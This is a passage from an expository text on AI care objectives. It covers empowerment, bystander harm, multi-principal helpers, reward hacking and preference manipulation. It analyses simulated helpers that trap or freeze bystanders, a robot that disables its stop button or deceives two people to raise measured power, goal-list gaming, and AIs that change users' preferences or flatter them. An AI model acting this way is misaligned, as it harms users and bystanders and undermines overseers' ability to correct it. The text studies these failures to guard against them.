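If a person chooses noisily among $k$ options, her power is greatest when $k$ is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta_h$ is how reliably she chooses. With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 6 options. She then gets what she wants 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 20 options, she gets what she wants only 28% of the time and has 0.65 bits. A robot maximizing empowerment instead would keep adding options.

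**Confirmation.** Suppose each order or confirmation has a 10% chance of being a mistake, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for either of two tasks is 0.891. One confirmation raises it to 0.964, but a second lowers it to 0.958 because of the extra delay, so the robot should ask once. The 2025 paper recommended asking twice because its formula left out the delay in the final, successful round.

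**Orders.** The robot has a reason to obey because an order that it always ignores gives nobody any power. But obeying gives people power only if they know what their orders will do. In an example from the 2025 paper, the robot can perform either of two tasks. If it labels a button for each and commits to the labels, a rational person has 1 bit of power. If it leaves the buttons unlabeled, she has to guess, and with $\zeta = 2$ her power is −1 bit. If it does one task without consulting her, her power is 0 bits, so the robot prefers this to following orders she doesn't understand.

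In Heitzig and Potham's example, the pause button matters only because pausing the robot is one more thing the person might want to do. Their robot, unlike the one in the off-switch game, doesn't treat being stopped as evidence that its action was bad for her. It weighs her being able to pause it against the help she would lose while it was paused. Suppose she can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with its help and 90 without. The robot keeps the pause button working only if it expects to be paused less than about 9% of the time. If she could reach only 50 goals without its help, the limit would fall to about 1%.

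Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot resists being paused or destroyed only when resisting increases human power by the robot's own measure, so it isn't clear that such resistance is undesirable. That defense assumes the measure and the robot's world model are right. A robot that overestimated its own helpfulness would disable its stop button just when people needed it, so the defense falls well short of guaranteeing that people can correct the robot.

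**Irreversible actions.** Carrying out an irreversible order ends the person's chance to change her mind, so a robot that values her future power has a reason to wait. Waiting helps if the order was a mistake, but the robot would have the same reason to delay a couple who had firmly decided to have a child.

The key-and-door simulation in the 2025 paper tested whether the robot could learn to help a person without knowing the person's goal. The person was behind a locked door, and the robot's list of possible goals contained every open cell in a small grid. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions. The simulation had only one person, so it couldn't test the fairness formula, and it didn't compare the objective with empowerment.

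Maximizing aggregate power can also lead the robot to deceive people. In another 2025 example, each of two people can cooperate or defect. If they predict each other correctly, one reaches her goal for certain and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each succeeds 75% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, this deception raises aggregate power from −3.32 to −1.83 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for differences between people's beliefs about each other and its own model of their behavior.

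The robot could also make people dependent on it. One suggestion for discouraging this is to have the robot plan as if it might break down or start working against people at any moment. This would give it a reason to preserve what people can do without it.

### Who writes the list

Putting goals into the measure solves the switchboard problem only if the designer chooses the list of goals well. Suppose the list includes both cupboards and each of the eight colors of the kitchen lights. A pedal that controls the lights then gives the woman 3 bits of power, while opening both cupboards gives her 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the measure by dividing some goals into more variations than others.

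Heitzig and Potham propose building the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals, which would avoid collecting data on each individual. They also describe a standard list that requires no judgment about which differences matter to people, because it counts every possible state or future history as a goal. In the hall with four rooms, that list would bring the original problem back, because each of the 512 ways to use the switches would become a goal. They also prove that in a simple one-step choice, a fully rational person's power is at least as high as her empowerment if each outcome is a separate goal and $\zeta$ is 1. The designer therefore still has to decide which differences matter to people.

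If the robot can influence the list of goals, it can raise its score without helping anyone. Someone who can reach two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. If the robot splits one of them into seven variations that she can also reach for certain, she appears to have 3 bits, although nothing in her life has changed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues confirm that a robot maximizing this kind of objective can manipulate which goals are counted, and they leave the analysis and a proposed repair to a companion manuscript. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate world model or list of goals. A fixed list would prevent the robot from adding easy goals later, but it would also permanently leave out any goals the designer missed.

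As a middle ground between their robot and an assistance game, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating the weights as she acts. This would stop rare goals from counting as much as common ones, but it would also bring back errors in inferring her goals.

### The model of the person

The robot also needs to know how a person would act if she had each goal. Other approaches also assume the robot has this knowledge. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), for example, the robot starts with a list of goals and a bank of possible policies for each one. Learning how people would act on each goal from their behavior is difficult because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, an observer can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it using behavior alone.

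Errors in the model can make a helper overestimate how much power it is giving someone. In the earlier example, a person with $\beta_h = 2$ did best with about 6 options. A robot that assumed $\beta_h = 3$ would offer her 19 and calculate that she had 2.40 bits of power. She would find the right option only 29% of the time and have 0.69 bits, less than if the robot had offered her 6. To notice the mistake, someone would have to compare the model's predictions with how often people get what they say they want.

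### Whether harmful goals should count

Heitzig and Potham's axioms treat all goals on the list alike, so being able to poison a neighbor adds as much to someone's power as being able to feed him. The objective discourages harm only by counting the power that victims lose.

Suppose Alice and Bob can each reach eight goals for certain, and a robot can give Alice a weapon that makes harming Bob a ninth. If she used it, Bob could reach only one goal. With all the exponents after $\zeta$ set to 1, and only one later moment considered, the robot would give her the weapon if it thought the chance of her using it was below about 1.6%. It would do so even if she had no other use for it, because the ability to harm Bob counts as a benefit to her. A longer horizon would make the robot more cautious. In the 2025 paper, a robot that values the future gives a person with about 100 goals a pill that causes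 permanent coma only if the chance of her taking it is below one in a million.

Harm that leaves people's abilities intact doesn't count. If Alice humiliates Bob but he can still reach all eight goals, his power is unchanged.

A designer could remove harmful goals from the list or give them a weight of zero. This seems right for the goal of harming Bob, but someone has to decide which goals are harmful, and many are harmful only in some circumstances. Opening a cupboard door is harmless unless someone is standing behind it. The robot would therefore need the kind of moral and social understanding that Heitzig and Potham hoped to make largely unnecessary by measuring power.

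## Protecting people the helper was not asked to help

A robot that assists one person usually works around other people. In a hospital, it may work for a nurse while sharing corridors with patients and other staff. Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic and studies assistive robots, has said that people won't regularly use a device that helps a patient unless it also makes the caregiver's life much easier. Yang and colleagues, who described the assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, tested what happens to bystanders when a helper's objective leaves them out.

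### Disempowerment as a loss

A helper disempowers a bystander if it leaves him worse off than he would have been under some reference policy:

$$J_B(\pi_A) < J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's expected empowerment or reward over time, $\pi_A$ is the helper's policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy used for comparison, which in the experiments is to act at random.

Suppose a cart blocks the way of the woman with the plates, so she can reach only 2 rooms (1 bit). If the robot pushes the cart into an alcove, she can reach 4 rooms (2 bits). If it pushes the cart into the hallway, she can reach 5 (2.32 bits), but her brother, who could reach 4 rooms, can now reach only the one he is in (0 bits). A robot that maximizes her empowerment chooses the hallway, which gives her 0.32 bits more than the alcove would and takes 2 bits from him.

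Such a helper disempowers the bystander whenever all the best plans for the user leave the bystander worse off than the reference policy would. If one of the best plans spares the bystander, the helper still has no reason to prefer it. Bottlenecks make this kind of harm likely, because a single object in a hallway can cut someone off from most of the places he could otherwise go.

### What the helpers did

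In their first experiments, Yang and colleagues built four small grids by hand. A simulated user and a bystander each had to reach a goal, and neither could move boxes or walk through the other. Each earned a separate reward and both could stand on the goal square at once, so they weren't competing. The user started in a corner, trapped by boxes. The helper knew neither goal and learned to increase the user's empowerment.

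| What the helper could do | What happened to the bystander |
|---|---|
| Push or pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box into the hallway he needed and left it there |
| Only push boxes next to it | It helped the user less, but disempowered him to a similar degree |
| Move any box, without having a body | It disempowered him even though it could not stand in his way |
| Move any box, or freeze him for four steps | It froze him more often as training went on |

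In the first grid, the helper could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did. The bystander ended up worse off in all four grids, including when the helper maximized the variance of the user's final positions, the number of states she could reach, or the entropy of her future states.

Yang and colleagues then moved the goals and the keys needed to enter them, producing 110 versions of the first grid. The helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the helper could not push the box there. The harm persisted when the two people had different goals, so it came from the layout rather than from conflicting goals.

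A larger experiment tested four levels of helper capability and two objectives on 400 generated 5-by-5 grids. The objective was either the user's empowerment or her chance of reaching her goal. For the second objective, the helper was given her goal, as if it had inferred it perfectly. Depending on capability and objective, helpers disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts. Some covered his goal with a box or turned an open route into a bottleneck, while others trapped or froze him.

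Helpers that knew the user's goal and could freeze the bystander did so in most layouts. The bystander might get in the user's way anywhere on her route, and once the boxes were cleared, the helper had little else to do for her. A helper that maximized the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze him. It estimated her empowerment by simulating three steps of random moves, and a bystander on the other side of the grid can hardly affect where she could be by then. Knowing the user's goal therefore doesn't protect bystanders, and may give a helper more reason to interfere with them.

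These rates are weak evidence of how often bystanders would suffer in a real home. The program that generated the layouts put boxes around the user and kept the others off the bystander's shortest path, so the user had a lot to gain and the bystander had a lot to lose. The simulated people could find a new route when blocked, but they followed fixed planning rules, whereas a real brother could shout, move the cart himself or complain to his sister. The results are still good evidence that the objective gives a helper no reason to avoid this harm.

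### Counting the bystander's empowerment too

An obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the helper maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the original helper had disempowered the bystander. They report that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. (An appendix to the first version of the paper counts an increase in 51 layouts, which would be 48%.) The remedy worked better than they had expected, but where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended up only about 2% higher than with a random helper.

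Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower with joint empowerment than with a helper that considered only her empowerment, while the bystander's reward was significantly higher. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is a failure, since a helper that accepts a smaller benefit to its user to protect others may better reflect what society wants. They also point out that joint empowerment would be hard to use with many bystanders, because the helper has to know what each of them can do.

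An equal weight may be too high for someone the helper is only supposed to avoid harming. With a weight $w$ on her brother's empowerment, the robot puts the cart in the alcove if $2w > 0.32$, or $w > 0.16$. Suppose it then has time to open one of two doors. One would take the woman from 4 rooms to 6 (0.58 bits), and the other would take her brother from 4 to 8 (1 bit). The robot opens the brother's door if $w > 0.58$, so with equal weights it gives priority to him, though he never asked for help. In this house, a weight between 0.16 and 0.58 protects the brother without putting him ahead of the woman, but other layouts would need other weights. Heitzig and Potham's fair aggregate would instead favor whichever of the two had less power.

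### Choosing the weights

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives agents adjustable "caring coefficients", which weight other agents' outcomes, and shows how much the right weight depends on the situation. In one example, two agents share a key that each needs to finish a task. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key but saves the second 90, so it returns the key at any weight above 1/90. Its behavior then stays the same up to a weight of 1. Above 1, it also lets the second agent go first, giving up 8 points so that the second gains 8.

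In another example, an agent could take a shortcut through someone's garden, which would upset the owner by 20 points. The agent walked around the garden when it gave the owner a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it built a fence, which lost it 50 points and forced a third agent to take a longer route as well. Giving one bystander more weight can therefore harm another.

*Be Considerate* also offers a way to protect people without working for them, which is to count only losses. Applied to the brother, the robot would use

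$$\min(\mathcal{E}_B, \mathcal{E}_{\text{ref}})$$

in place of his empowerment $\mathcal{E}_B$, where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is his empowerment at the start. Blocking the hallway lowers this term from 2 bits to 0, but opening a new door for him adds nothing. Even with a weight of 1, the robot puts the cart in the alcove and then opens the woman's door. This seems closer to what most people owe a stranger. It isn't a complete safeguard, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent may still do harm and then just enough good to balance it.

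Counting losses makes the choice of reference more important, because a random reference can hide harm. Suppose a robot acting at random would block the hallway half the time, leaving the brother with 1 bit on average. A helper that leaves him with 1.2 bits appears to benefit him, although he would have had 2 if the robot had stood still.

Research on side effects suggests other reference points. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares the current situation with the starting state, or with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, either throughout or only in place of its last action. But doing nothing isn't always safe, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out. A robot that stops in a doorway with a pan of boiling water is a danger to people nearby. Comparing with inaction throughout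 can also lead an agent to undo its own useful work once it has collected the reward. Comparing with inaction only in place of the last action removes that incentive.

Weighting also requires the quantities to be comparable, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Measuring everyone's empowerment in bits gives a common unit, but equal amounts may not be equally valuable. One bit might let the brother choose whether to leave the house but only let his sister choose between two closets.

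### Helpers with several principals

If the brother has as much claim on the robot as his sister does, he is a second principal (a person on whose behalf the robot acts) rather than a bystander. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to this case. The robot maximizes a combination of the principals' rewards, such as their sum or the reward of whoever is worst off.

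This makes the robot harder to teach. With one person, it only has to learn which option she likes best. But suppose the woman values soup at 0.55 and pizza at 0.45, and her brother values salad at 0.55 and pizza at 0.45. Pizza has the highest total (0.90), but neither person would choose it, so a robot that saw only their favorites would never learn to serve it.

People also gain a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose it watches two people each choose a temperature, then sets the heating to the average. Alice wants 20°C and chooses that. Bob wants 24°C, and he can get it by choosing 28°C. According to a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, the only methods immune to such manipulation limit the choice to two outcomes, let one person decide, or choose at random between methods of these kinds.

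*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper from the same year, proposes making people live with the direct consequences of what they demonstrate. It proves that nobody gains by misleading the robot if these consequences matter enough to each person compared with what the robot does later. In the heating example, suppose Bob's discomfort is the square of the distance from 24°C. If he has to sit in the temperature he chooses, and minds this as much as the final setting, his best choice falls from 28°C to 24.8°C. In a vote with three people and three options, giving the vote itself direct consequences reduces the share of preferences open to manipulation from 1/3 to 1/9.

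This remedy works only for people who get a turn at the controls, and many bystanders don't. Joint empowerment has an advantage because it doesn't rely on anyone's demonstrated preferences, so Bob can't gain by exaggerating his.

Even with honest principals, fixed weights may be a mistake. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Suppose the robot promises to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing.

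Critch and Russell prove that when principals have different beliefs, an agent can generally be Pareto optimal, by the principals' own expectations, only if it shifts weight towards whoever predicts better. In their example, Alice and Bob start with equal weight, and Alice thinks a cake is nine times as likely to be red as Bob does. If it is red, her weight becomes nine times his. This rule suits companies negotiating a joint venture, but it is a poor rule for care because a child or a confused patient would lose influence with each wrong prediction, and a bystander never agreed to be weighted this way.

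### Rules and loyalty

A designer can also protect people with rules, so that protection doesn't depend entirely on getting the weights right. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant that solves

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_i w_i\,U_i(a)$$

where $U_i$ is each user's utility and $\mathcal{F}$ contains only the actions that explicit rules allow. If one rule forbids blocking the hallway, no benefit to the woman can justify trapping her brother. But the rule would also stop the robot from briefly blocking the hallway to reach her if she had collapsed.

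One study tested 26 language models on rules about whose instructions take priority, who may see confidential information, and when a group can meet. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. The best model at scheduling, GLM-5.3, found a valid meeting time 80.1% of the time. All the people in these tests were users, so the results show how well assistants balance their users' interests but not whether they protect anyone else.

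The helper also shouldn't give much weight to some non-users' interests. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study agents that act for one person while talking to another whose interests may conflict, such as a vendor in a negotiation. A tenant whose assistant cared equally about the landlord would probably pay too much rent. The assistant can reasonably try to get a lower rent at the landlord's expense, but it shouldn't lock him out of his building. A single weight on the landlord's utility can't express this difference, which depends on the kinds of loss the assistant is allowed to cause.

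A helper can harm bystanders in many ways besides blocking their movement. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. An assistant may draw sensitive conclusions about someone who never used it, or treat a visitor's remark as its user's instruction. A helper that protected only the brother's ability to move around the house would have no reason to keep his medical history private. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so it can't show how common these problems are.

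## Checking a care objective for proxy failure

Goodhart's law applies to every care objective, but the failures have a few known causes that a designer can look for before deployment. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional failure comes from ordinary error in an estimate. Suppose a helper gives weight to a woman's reward. It estimates how much each of many favors would benefit her, then picks the favor with the highest estimate. This selects for large benefits, but also for large overestimates. If true benefits and errors both follow normal distributions centered on zero with the same spread, a favor that looks worth 4 is worth 2 on average. If the helper gives her reward a weight of 1 and the favor takes effort worth 3, the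 helper goes ahead when it shouldn't. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest kind of failure to beat, because the helper can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to lower its estimates. The helper will still sometimes pick the wrong favor, because the corrected estimates are still inexact.

Extremal failure occurs when optimization leads to situations where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Empowerment failed this way in Lunar Lander, where giving it some weight helped players land but giving it too much made the copilot hover.

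In causal failure, the helper changes the measure's value without changing what it was supposed to track. A robot that maximizes goal-attainment power can do this by splitting one listed goal into several variations. Learned measures can fail less obviously. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that favors long answers because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Optimizing against that model produces longer answers that are no better.

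In adversarial failure, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. This can happen in an assistance game with several people, as when Bob exaggerates the temperature he wants. A trained helper can also exploit the measure, much as Joshua Gans's daughter did when he paid her for her brother's trips to the toilet. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, so the paper's results may not carry over to stronger models.

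### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could ever make things worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected reward according to the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

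An agent that switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then improves its score while doing worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the designer rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one.

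But this safety is lost if the robot can randomize its actions. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9. But the owner values the first policy at 1 and the second at 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rates every policy the same. The proof is easiest for policies that can depend on the past. Suppose an unhackable proxy and the true reward agree on a best and a worst policy. An agent can mix these two policies by picking one at random at the start. Any other policy ties with some mixture under the true reward and with some mixture under the proxy. If those mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy by one measure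 and loses to it by the other, which makes the proxy hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore match the true reward's ranking everywhere.

This theorem leaves almost no room for a care objective that is simpler than what the designer cares about and still safe under every policy. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or among policies that are nearly deterministic. The exception is finite sets of policies, for which some imperfect but informative proxy is always unhackable. A helper restricted to a finite set of behaviors could therefore be safe with an imperfect objective, but checking this requires knowing how the true reward ranks those behaviors.

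Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict because it counts any misranked pair, even one that an agent is unlikely to encounter. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward function might badly undervalue solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to solve it while learning to wash dishes.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. It starts with a proxy $\tilde{r}$ that correlates with the true reward $r$ under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse than the reference by the true reward:

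$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is more useful for testing because it concerns the results of optimization. It also has the same form as the condition for disempowering a bystander.

### Changing what the recipient wants

Suppose the woman with the plates wants the left cupboard, whose door sticks, so the robot can open it only 70% of the time. The right cupboard is already open. If the robot can talk her into wanting the right one 95% of the time, then persuading her scores 0.95 and opening the left door scores 0.7. Any objective that scores results by the recipient's goals or preferences has this problem, because a helper can raise the score by changing what she wants instead of what she gets. Standard empowerment avoids it because it doesn't use her goals.

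*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change, partly because of what the AI does. In its main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing, which is worth 0. Before any exposure, Bob rates each one at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each one at +100. The table shows the total score if the AI exposes him in every round.

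| Preferences used to score each round | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that moment | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 | +200 | +300 |

An AI that maximizes Bob's satisfaction moment by moment will convert him if it plans three rounds ahead. An AI that maximizes his judgment of everything at the end will convert him even if there is only one round. Carroll and colleagues compare the first objective to those of recommender systems trained on clicks, and the second to standard RLHF. In standard RLHF, people judge a finished response, so a model can gain by flattering them or hiding information.

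Judging by Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. This approach can even push someone away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that judges by his present ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him in that life even though he is miserable.

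Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds the option of limiting how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences. The main remedies have different costs:

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Plan only one step ahead | Misses influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
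| Use the preferences the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on them, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Forbid any change to how preferences would have developed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only choice |
| Choose one set of preferences as correct | Someone has to decide which set |
| Act only if no possible version of the person would prefer that the AI had done nothing | Rules out all action when those versions disagree strongly |
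| Limit the shift from a baseline | Someone has to choose the baseline, which depends on culture and stage of life |

The fifth is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows only inaction with Bob, because his present self objects to every exposure. That is a good result for conspiracy theories but would be a poor one for a tutor or a therapist, whose work is largely to influence people. A good teacher could produce the same numbers, −100 followed by +100, if Bob hated his first swimming lesson and loved the rest. A designer therefore has to judge which influence is legitimate.

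*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment with 200 people in which conversations with language models temporarily shifted their priorities towards more personal concerns.

### Satisfaction in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on satisfaction as a proxy. It analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using a tool that kept individual conversations private. One language model filtered out conversations with negligible risk, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

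Severe potential was rare. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that it appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

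The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who later regretted following Claude's advice might never have returned to say so. Users had usually asked for what they got, such as a verdict on a partner or a message to send. Some who sent a message Claude had drafted later said it didn't sound like them.

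In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, risky conversations got more approval than average. Approval fell below average only where there were signs of distorted judgments or actions, not distorted beliefs.

The fall partly results from the method, since the signs of harm to judgments and actions often included expressions of regret. The result for beliefs is more informative. Someone who has come to believe a false story also uses that belief when rating the conversation, so the rating doesn't reveal the harm, as when the converted Bob judges his own conversion. Satisfaction may still be a reasonable proxy for benefit when people can check the result, as with working code, but it is a poor one when the help affects the judgment they would use to check it.

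These are correlations from 2025 models. To test whether optimizing for approval makes disempowering replies more common, the researchers also wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model (a model trained to predict which replies people favor) to select among them. Selecting from more replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much, even though the preference model had also learned to favor honesty and harmlessness.

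Asking people which advice would help them more in the longer term, as well as which they prefer now, may help check for proxy failure. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), 159 people compared advice from a language model with advice from a version retrained to be less sycophantic. The retrained version had a 49.5% chance of being preferred on the spot, but a 56.3% chance of being judged more helpful in the longer term. The study did not measure whether its advice actually helped people more.

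Another option is to ask people for a rating later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated 71 of their conversations with language models twice, about 44 hours apart. Only their trust changed significantly, mostly downwards. The evidence is weak ($p = 0.045$, with several ratings compared), but collecting a second rating takes little effort.

### Seven tests for a care objective

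To test an objective, a designer needs a second measure that the helper doesn't optimize. This is easy in a simulation, because the designer sets the recipient's goal and can record whether she reaches it. The designer then makes one change at a time and compares the helper with a robot that stands still and one that acts at random. An objective fails if the helper's score rises while the recipient, or someone else, ends up worse off than with either comparison robot.

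| Change | Objectives most at risk | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Add influence that no goal needs, such as extra light switches | Empowerment; goal-attainment power if the list includes trivial outcomes | The helper keeps the switches working and leaves the doors shut |
| Scramble the link between goals and results | Goal revelation, effective empowerment | The score stays high while the person never gets what she wants |
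| Add a bystander | Any objective with a single recipient | The helper blocks or traps the bystander |
| Pair the helper with a selfish partner | Weighted rewards, weighted expected free energy | The helper keeps giving, and has less left for anyone else |
| Let the helper influence the recipient's goals | Goal inference, assistance games, weighted rewards, expected free energy | The recipient is satisfied at the end, but her earlier self would have objected |
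| Sweep the weight on others from zero upwards | Weighted rewards, inequity aversion, joint empowerment | Total welfare falls over part of the range, or the helper destroys rewards to even them out |
| Increase optimization pressure | All, especially those with learned estimates | The score keeps rising after the second measure has started to fall |

The first two tests come from counterexamples by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. A designer has to build both situations deliberately, because randomly generated environments may contain neither.

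Testing only a few settings can miss a failure. In the example of the borrowed car, welfare fell only when the shared weight was between 5/12 and 5/8, so tests at 0.4 and 0.7 would both miss it. An AI that maximizes Bob's satisfaction moment by moment gains nothing from converting him over two rounds but does gain over three. Clickbait shows the opposite pattern, because it benefits an AI that plans one step ahead but not one that takes lost trust into account. Yang and colleagues found that making a helper more capable didn't always make it more harmful to bystanders, so testing only the weakest and strongest helpers could miss harm from those in between. The harm also depended on the objective. A helper that could only push boxes parked itself on the bystander's goal when it maximized the user's empowerment, but not when it pursued the user's known goal.

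The last test matters most for a system that will keep improving. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a proxy equal to the true goal plus an error. Strong optimization of the proxy does little damage when the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

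Suppose 1 option in 100 is disastrous and the helper's estimate mistakenly ranks it above every safe one. A helper that picks the best-looking of 10 random options chooses a disaster about 10% of the time. With 100 options this rises to 63%, and with 1,000 to more than 99.99%. The estimate is equally inaccurate each time, but the more options the helper searches, the more likely it is to find one of the errors. The change can also be abrupt, as in experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues where the true reward rose with the proxy and then collapsed. The designer should therefore measure both the true reward and the proxy at many levels of optimization.

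Passing all seven tests wouldn't prove that an objective is safe. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a simplified objective will almost always misrank some pair of policies, and testing can only show whether the helper has found such a pair yet.

### How well the defenses work

Soft maximization is mainly a defense against extremal failure, which *Embedded Agency* attributes to "optimizing too hard". It works if the errors are small. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule with $\beta_r = 5$, if a robot has 100 equally good actions and overrates one of them by 1 bit, it chooses that action 24% of the time. If it overrates the action by 2 bits, this rises to 91%, so soft maximization gives little protection.

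A quantilizer, one of the alternatives that Skalse and colleagues list, chooses at random from a top fraction of ordinary options. In the earlier example, where 1% of options are disasters, choosing from the top 10% limits the chance of a disaster to about 10%, however many options the helper searches. That is still far too high, and widening the fraction to lower it makes the helper less useful.

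Uncertainty about the objective deals well with regressional failure and gives a helper reason to ask or wait. It protects only against errors the designer has allowed for, so it fails when the true objective isn't among the possibilities the helper considers. It also doesn't settle which of someone's changing preferences should count. That problem remains even when Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all of Bob's possible preferences and exactly how they change.

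Combining measures helps only if they fail in different situations and the designer combines them well. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several metrics follows similar dynamics to using one. A weighted sum of two reward functions is also a reward function, so the theorem on hackability still applies. Suppose a designer adds the woman's empowerment in bits to the chance that she gets the cupboard she wants. The pedal that controls the kitchen lights scores 3 + 0 = 3, and opening both cupboards scores 1.6 + 1 = 2.6, so the robot chooses the pedal. If the designer multiplies the two measures instead, the pedal scores 0 and the cupboards score 1.6, so the robot opens the cupboards. No way of combining these measures will protect her brother, because neither includes him.

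Human reviewers can catch failures that no formula covers, if they know what to look for. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who oversaw an AI system for three months. The tutors were unsure what they were supposed to achieve, whether their interventions made any difference, and how the AI worked. By the second workshop, they were asking for a shared definition of how the AI should behave.

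Reviewers also need to see enough of the interaction history to notice patterns that develop over weeks. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, so they can miss such patterns. If the reviewer is also the recipient, the helper may already have changed the judgment that the review depends on. It is safer to use a reviewer who doesn't rely on the helper, and to give that person a record of what the recipient wanted before the help began.

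## Judging whether an objective captures compassion

A care objective can pass every test for proxy failure and still have little to do with compassion, because the tests may show only that someone reaches her goals. A suffering person may need something else.

Consider a man whose wife died last month. He spends most of the day in a kitchen chair. He has told the robot that he wants nothing done, and he means it. He is physically able to go anywhere, and his friends would come if he called.

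### Five criteria

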